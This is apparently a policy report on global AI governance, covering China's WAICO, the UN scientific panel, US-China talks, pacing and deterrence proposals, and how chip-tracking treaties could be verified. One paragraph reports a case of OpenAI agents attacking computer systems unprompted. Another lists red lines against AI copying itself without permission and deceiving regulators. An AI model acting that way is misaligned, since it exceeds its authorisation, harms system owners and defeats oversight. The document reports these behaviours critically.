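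Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, worries instead that competing developers will neglect safety as they approach human-level AI. In early 2025 he suggested an international research centre, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, for the last stages of developing it. An inspectorate like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a wider body resembling the UN would decide how to use the technology. His plan would restrict frontier developers, including his own company, far more than anything the UN's advisers proposed.

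China's official position is that the UN should lead and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned of an AI "monopoly" and proposed a new World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as China's response to developing countries that want to close the gap in AI. China also has a more direct interest, because it could cite the founding agreement against American export controls. The agreement commits members to an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law.

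In Shanghai on 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization, with Guterres present, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November the organisation had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, as 曹 and 孙 reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, and China was still working to get the organisation running.

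Any state may apply to join WAICO, but its council must approve the application. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, lists the first 37 members. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and Iran, but no G7 country or EU member. Kazakhstan is on the list and has also joined Pax Silica, so countries do not always have to choose between the two. SESEC leaves open whether members will have a real say or simply adopt standards that China has written.

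WAICO is also far from being an AI version of the IAEA. The functions Magliveras lists from the signed agreement include matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, training people, and coordinating rules and standards. The agreement covers only civilian AI. A proposal on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, went much further and called for WAICO to have authority to monitor compliance with safety standards.

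In a joint statement on AI in July 2025, the leaders of Russia and the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, also called for the UN to be at the centre. Kortunov, a Russian foreign policy expert, argued in a Chinese state newspaper in early 2025 that others should carry on without the United States and Britain if necessary, beginning with modest voluntary steps. But not all BRICS members back China's organisation, WAICO. India and the UAE were missing from WAICO's list in the summer and have joined Pax Silica.

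For many developing countries, the main concern is access. In 2024, the advisory body found that none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big models was in a developing country. Their governments also object to learning about rules after others have written them. The G7 did not consult them on its plan for "trusted partners" in AI, according to The Next Web (2026). *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) reports that the African Union has asked since at least 2022 for Africans to define their own approach.

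Widening access to AI can conflict with keeping it safe. A government that hopes to receive chips and models has little reason to demand strict limits on them, and Chatham House found that anxiety about access had made many countries less interested in strict governance. A universal agreement that reflected what most members wanted might therefore do more to spread AI than to restrain it.

### The scientific panel and the Geneva dialogue

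The General Assembly acted on the first two of the advisers' recommendations in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Guterres picked 40 panel members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The members come from universities, companies, governments and civil society, and will serve for three years.

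In February 2026 the United States requested a vote on the list, which the Assembly would probably otherwise have approved without one. The Assembly approved it by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the nominee had close links to Russian state institutions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as The Republic reported. South Korea, Australia and Israel, all founders of Pax Silica, also supported an EU statement welcoming the panel. These governments evidently see no contradiction between joining a US-led supply-chain partnership and supporting a UN scientific body.

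The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had about three months to prepare its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, which it published on 1 July. The panel's main warning was that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also said that governments need evidence to make good rules but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the problems the panel identified included the lack of robust ways to evaluate AI agents. The panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument around the world and found that most governance was voluntary and took place inside companies.

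Governments, companies and researchers discussed the findings at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The main result was a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would link existing initiatives and help groups of countries work together on shared problems. Costa Rica suggested aiming for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with common terms, comparable risk categories and compatible systems for reporting incidents. Chatham House thinks this could help countries outside the US–China rivalry and spare companies the cost of repeated certification, but notes that it cannot bind either country.

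The proposal is sensible, and it is revealing that participants in a forum with a seat for every country mainly suggested helping smaller coalitions work better together. The next dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The advisers had wanted two a year, but governments settled for one.

### Why the United States objects

The United States strongly opposed the project at a Security Council debate in September 2025, the day before the dialogue's launch, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that the US rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Before the vote on the panel, the American representative called both bodies a "significant overreach". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try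 to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.

The panel's job is to summarise research, so it cannot regulate or stifle anything. But the Americans could reasonably worry about where it might lead. The advisory body suggested that the panel commission research on whether the world needs an AI agency, and wrote that AI might one day require international monitoring and enforcement. A government that opposes such an agency in principle has some reason to resist early steps towards it, though by resisting it gives up influence over them.

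The United States has endorsed some texts that China also supports. It signed the New Delhi Declaration, and in September 2026 it joined China and the rest of the G20 in a ministers' statement in favour of pro-innovation policy, as the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reported. Neither text restricts what American companies may build. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* says the United States supports multilateralism only when doing so preserves its freedom to compete with China. That explanation fits the record better than a general hostility to working with Beijing.

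### Whether weak agreements are worth having

The most common objection to the UN route is that an agreement acceptable to every government will demand very little of any of them. Chatham House makes this criticism of the UN's consensus process and adds that the UN has no means of enforcement and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. Chatham House thinks serious cooperation may come only after a crisis. The UN's record so far is consistent with this criticism. Magliveras, who believes AI needs global rules, found that the UN's current initiatives cannot produce binding law and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

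Supporters reply that governments need a shared understanding of the problem before they can agree on what to do. The advisory body modelled its panel partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which began work in 1988 and helped bring about a UN climate treaty four years later, which is quick by diplomatic standards. But global emissions kept rising for decades, because agreeing on the science did not settle who should pay for acting on it. AI also changes much faster than the climate, so an annual report can be out of date before governments have discussed it.

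Turbov and colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from international bodies as different as NATO and the African Union, and found that the bodies are converging on similar goals, including accountability for automated decisions, data protection and help for workers. The bodies differ over methods, but Turbov thinks countries can accept each other's rules if the rules achieve the same result. This is encouraging for agreement on everyday uses of AI, but much less so for frontier AI, where the hard question is whether a government would restrain its own companies when a rival might not do the same.

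The panel could still contribute modestly there. It includes American and Chinese scientists, and a danger they describe together is harder for either government to dismiss as the other's propaganda. But a similar group of experts had already produced an international report on AI safety after the Bletchley summit, so the UN mainly adds a much wider membership. This helps the 118 countries that other initiatives left out, but those countries are not building frontier AI.

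## Whether an agreement with China could be reached and checked

The United States and China have also been negotiating directly. They have put a little in writing, and American officials have claimed more in interviews.

### What the two governments have agreed

The first US-China commitment on AI came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi stated that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Officials from the two countries had held talks on AI in Geneva earlier that year. The commitment required little of either side, since neither had said it wanted software to make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance.

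During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides took a more practical step. They agreed to set up an AI dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a White House fact sheet listed the same two items and called the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Officials had already held a first session that month as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

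The incident channel could matter a great deal if it works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a case from that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, Beijing might have mistaken the accident for an American operation. A quick warning would serve both governments' interests even if they barely trusted each other.

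But the governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, which incidents they must report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article cites Christopher LaRoche's argument in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. A government could also choose not to use the channel if it wanted to hide an embarrassing incident.

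Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese state news agency's account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. In it, Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, and Trump called for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

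BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders also agreed to set up minimum guardrails, but it did not say what these would be. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side has explained how the military understanding would work. Even if they did, it would be very hard to check, because an inspector who examined a drone could not tell whether its operators would switch it to autonomous mode in a war.

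Trump seems more willing to make a deal with Xi than with all countries at once. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump opposes worldwide rules. His position leaves room for a US–China deal, but so far the two governments have promised only to talk and to warn each other, and neither has accepted a limit on the models its companies may build.

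### Common ground outside the negotiations

Scientists from both countries have gone further towards agreement than their governments. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Western and Chinese researchers for unofficial talks, known as Track II diplomacy. A statement they agreed in Beijing set out "red lines" that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without permission and deceiving regulators. These resemble the dangers in the Seoul ministers' statement, which China's government did not sign. Chinese experts evidently share these concerns, but they cannot commit their government.

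Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in what each country tells its own public. They collected 44 documents in April 2024, including national policies, corporate white papers and the papers that companies publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages labelled each relevant passage by the risk or type of rule it discussed, then graded the overlap between the two countries as strong, moderate or weak. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap in several areas, including transparency towards users.

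The grades depend on the researchers' judgement, and the study used about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones. Trump has since rescinded one of the most important American sources, Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. As with Turbov's comparison of international bodies, agreement about everyday uses of AI is a poor guide to whether a government would restrict its own frontier developers. So although the study gives good reason to think officials would have plenty to discuss, it is rather weak evidence that they could agree on limits.

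American voters might tolerate some limits on AI. In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. But the question did not mention China, and people who want rules at home may feel differently about a treaty with a competitor.

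### Whether democracies should agree among themselves first

Amodei's September essay is the best-known attempt to fit China into a coalition strategy. He proposes pacing, or limiting how fast frontier AI improves so that safety work can keep up. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic has promised to do this whatever its competitors decide. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". Amodei says the steps need not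 happen strictly in order, but he wants the United States to keep its lead throughout. He also asked the US government to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking machines, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres.

China's commerce ministry saw Amodei's essay as evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gathered three researchers to criticise it. One of them, technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei is openly trying to slow China down and widen the American lead, while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

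Xiang describes the plan fairly, since Amodei does want both cooperation and containment. The two can coexist, as they did in 1972, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty limiting nuclear missiles while Washington and its allies were still restricting exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. But Amodei's plan would require China to accept being far behind, which the Soviet Union did not have to do because it had roughly caught up in missiles by then.

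Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will reject any deal on the pace of AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, as an equal slowdown by both countries would. They think the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to use its hold over the chip trade to throttle China's AI development, and then give up the threat in return for a deal that slows both sides.

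This changes the purpose of the chip controls. If a government intends to keep them whatever China does, it cannot offer to lift them, so China gains little by agreeing to anything. Washington has not said whether it would lift its controls in return for an agreement. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and that the military understanding had nothing to do with that competition.

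The leverage from chip sales may also be shrinking. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because they were building their own supply, although he thought China was probably many years behind. If China no longer wants the chips, it has little reason to make concessions for them. Washington could offer the better chips it still refuses to sell, which would be a stronger incentive but also more dangerous if the deal later collapsed.

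In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang rely on deterrence instead. They argue that if a state came close to dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage it, starting with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and escalating if necessary to strikes on its data centres. Knowing this, each state would hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

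Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a signed agreement. But each side would still have to know what the other was building and how close it was to success, which is much of what inspections are meant to establish. A spy's report that a rival is six months from superintelligence would be hard to confirm, but a government would be afraid to ignore it. Nuclear deterrence works by threatening retaliation after an attack, whereas this version requires a state to strike first, based on a forecast of its rival's progress.

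### An illustration of when a deal would hold

A deal can benefit both countries and still collapse if each would gain more by cheating. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, and that a side which secretly carries on while the other holds back gets 4. A cheater who is caught keeps the 4 but pays a penalty. Keeping the deal is the better choice when

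3 > 4 − (chance of detection × penalty)

or, put more simply, when the chance of detection times the penalty is more than 1. If the chance of detection is 50%, the penalty must exceed 2. If it is only 10%, the penalty must exceed 10, which is more than three times what the deal was worth to the cheater in the first place.

Poor inspections can be good enough if the penalty for cheating is large, but it is not obvious who could impose a large penalty on the United States or China. The United States could cut off China's supply of chips, if it had not already done so, and China could cut off the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need. Either move would also hurt the country making it, so a cheater might bet that the other would not follow through.

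The result also depends heavily on valuing cheating at 4. A government that expected superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage might value cheating at 20, and then even a 50% chance of detection would require a penalty above 34. Once a cheater has such an advantage, nobody may be able to punish it. The example also leaves out false accusations, the harm to the side that kept its word, and the future gains that two countries risk losing if they expect to deal with each other for decades. The risk of losing those gains makes cheating less attractive, while fear of being cheated makes it more attractive.

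### How inspectors could count and watch the chips

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out in detail how the two countries might check on each other. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. Their treaty would therefore halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Much of the checking would be the same under a milder deal that only slowed progress.

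The treaty measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations used to create a model. It would prohibit any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. These limits are strict enough to prohibit training DeepSeek-R1 again. That Chinese model, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

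Enforcement would depend on tracking chips. Intelligence and police agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, whistleblowers, electricity consumption and inspections at short notice. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation that assumes normal training efficiency, 16 H100s would take around five years to reach the prohibited level, but less than three weeks to reach the level that requires approval. A cheater could try to link many such groups over the internet, but each additional site would increase the risk of discovery.

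Inspectors in the monitored data centres would have to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. At first they would need continuous physical access. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the checking, so fewer inspectors would have to be on site.

The United States and China would be the first members of the council governing the treaty, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to persuade nearly everyone else to join by offering security and access to AI infrastructure, and by using sanctions if necessary. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, while a pause by both countries might last a couple of years before a developer elsewhere did. A US–China deal would therefore gain useful time, but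 they think other countries must eventually join for a pause to be permanent.

They acknowledge the treaty's drawbacks. The world would go without some useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspectors might leak sensitive information, and some of the monitoring powers could help authoritarian governments. The United States would give up its technological lead, which Amodei wants to preserve and which Goldstein and Salib think China will not accept as permanent. They also concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and propose working towards it in stages.

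### What inspectors could miss

Counting chips works less well as developers learn to do more with each one. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, and later estimates put the halving time lower. At the 2024 rate, a training run at the treaty's limit two years after signing would achieve as much as a run with eight times the compute would have on the day of signing. That is roughly twice the compute that went into DeepSeek-R1.

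The council could keep lowering the limit, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues would also ban research into better training methods. That ban would be far harder to verify than limits on data centres, because a researcher can work out the crucial idea on a whiteboard and test it on a modest number of chips. It would also require governments to monitor what scientists work on. Many democracies would resist this, though some autocracies might welcome it.

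Even the distinction between training a model and using one is becoming less clear. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many tasks and then adjust it according to the results. Most of the computing can go into the attempts, which look much like ordinary use. Models also do a growing share of AI research, so a data centre running only approved models might still be helping to design forbidden ones.

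Amodei's embedded evaluators could catch some of this, since they would see the research as well as the hardware. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But American officials would be unlikely to trust reports from evaluators who answered to Beijing, and Anthropic probably wouldn't want Chinese evaluators in its laboratories. The idea is much easier to apply within a coalition than between the United States and China.

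No treaty could recall AI models whose weights have already been released for download. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy can run the model, modify it or remove its safeguards. Developers in both countries have released such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A single release would permanently defeat a treaty that aims to keep dangerous abilities away from criminals. It would matter less to a treaty that aims only to stop AI from getting more capable, because existing copies do not improve much by themselves. A pacing deal would therefore need rules on publishing weights as well as on training, and China might see the publishing rules as an attack on the strategy that has made its models popular abroad.

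The Biological Weapons Convention is the most discouraging precedent. It took effect in 1975 with no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union, which had co-sponsored it, then ran a very large secret weapons programme. In the 1990s governments drafted a protocol that would have required members to declare certain laboratories and admit inspectors. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheaters and would expose American biodefence work and drug companies' commercial secrets.

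The objection that cheating is hard to detect is weaker for frontier AI than for bioweapons. A bioweapons laboratory can fit in a small building and use the same equipment as a vaccine maker, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Hiding one would be more like hiding a uranium enrichment plant. Detection will become harder, though, if better methods let developers build dangerous models with much less hardware.

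The complaint about secrets applies here almost unchanged. An inspector in an American data centre might be near a model worth billions of dollars or military work that the government would never show to China, and Chinese officials would have the same worry about their own data centres. Devices that reported how a chip was being used without revealing the model on it would answer much of this objection. But Scher and colleagues' plan leaves the signatories to develop these devices, and each government would have to be convinced that the other had not tampered with them.
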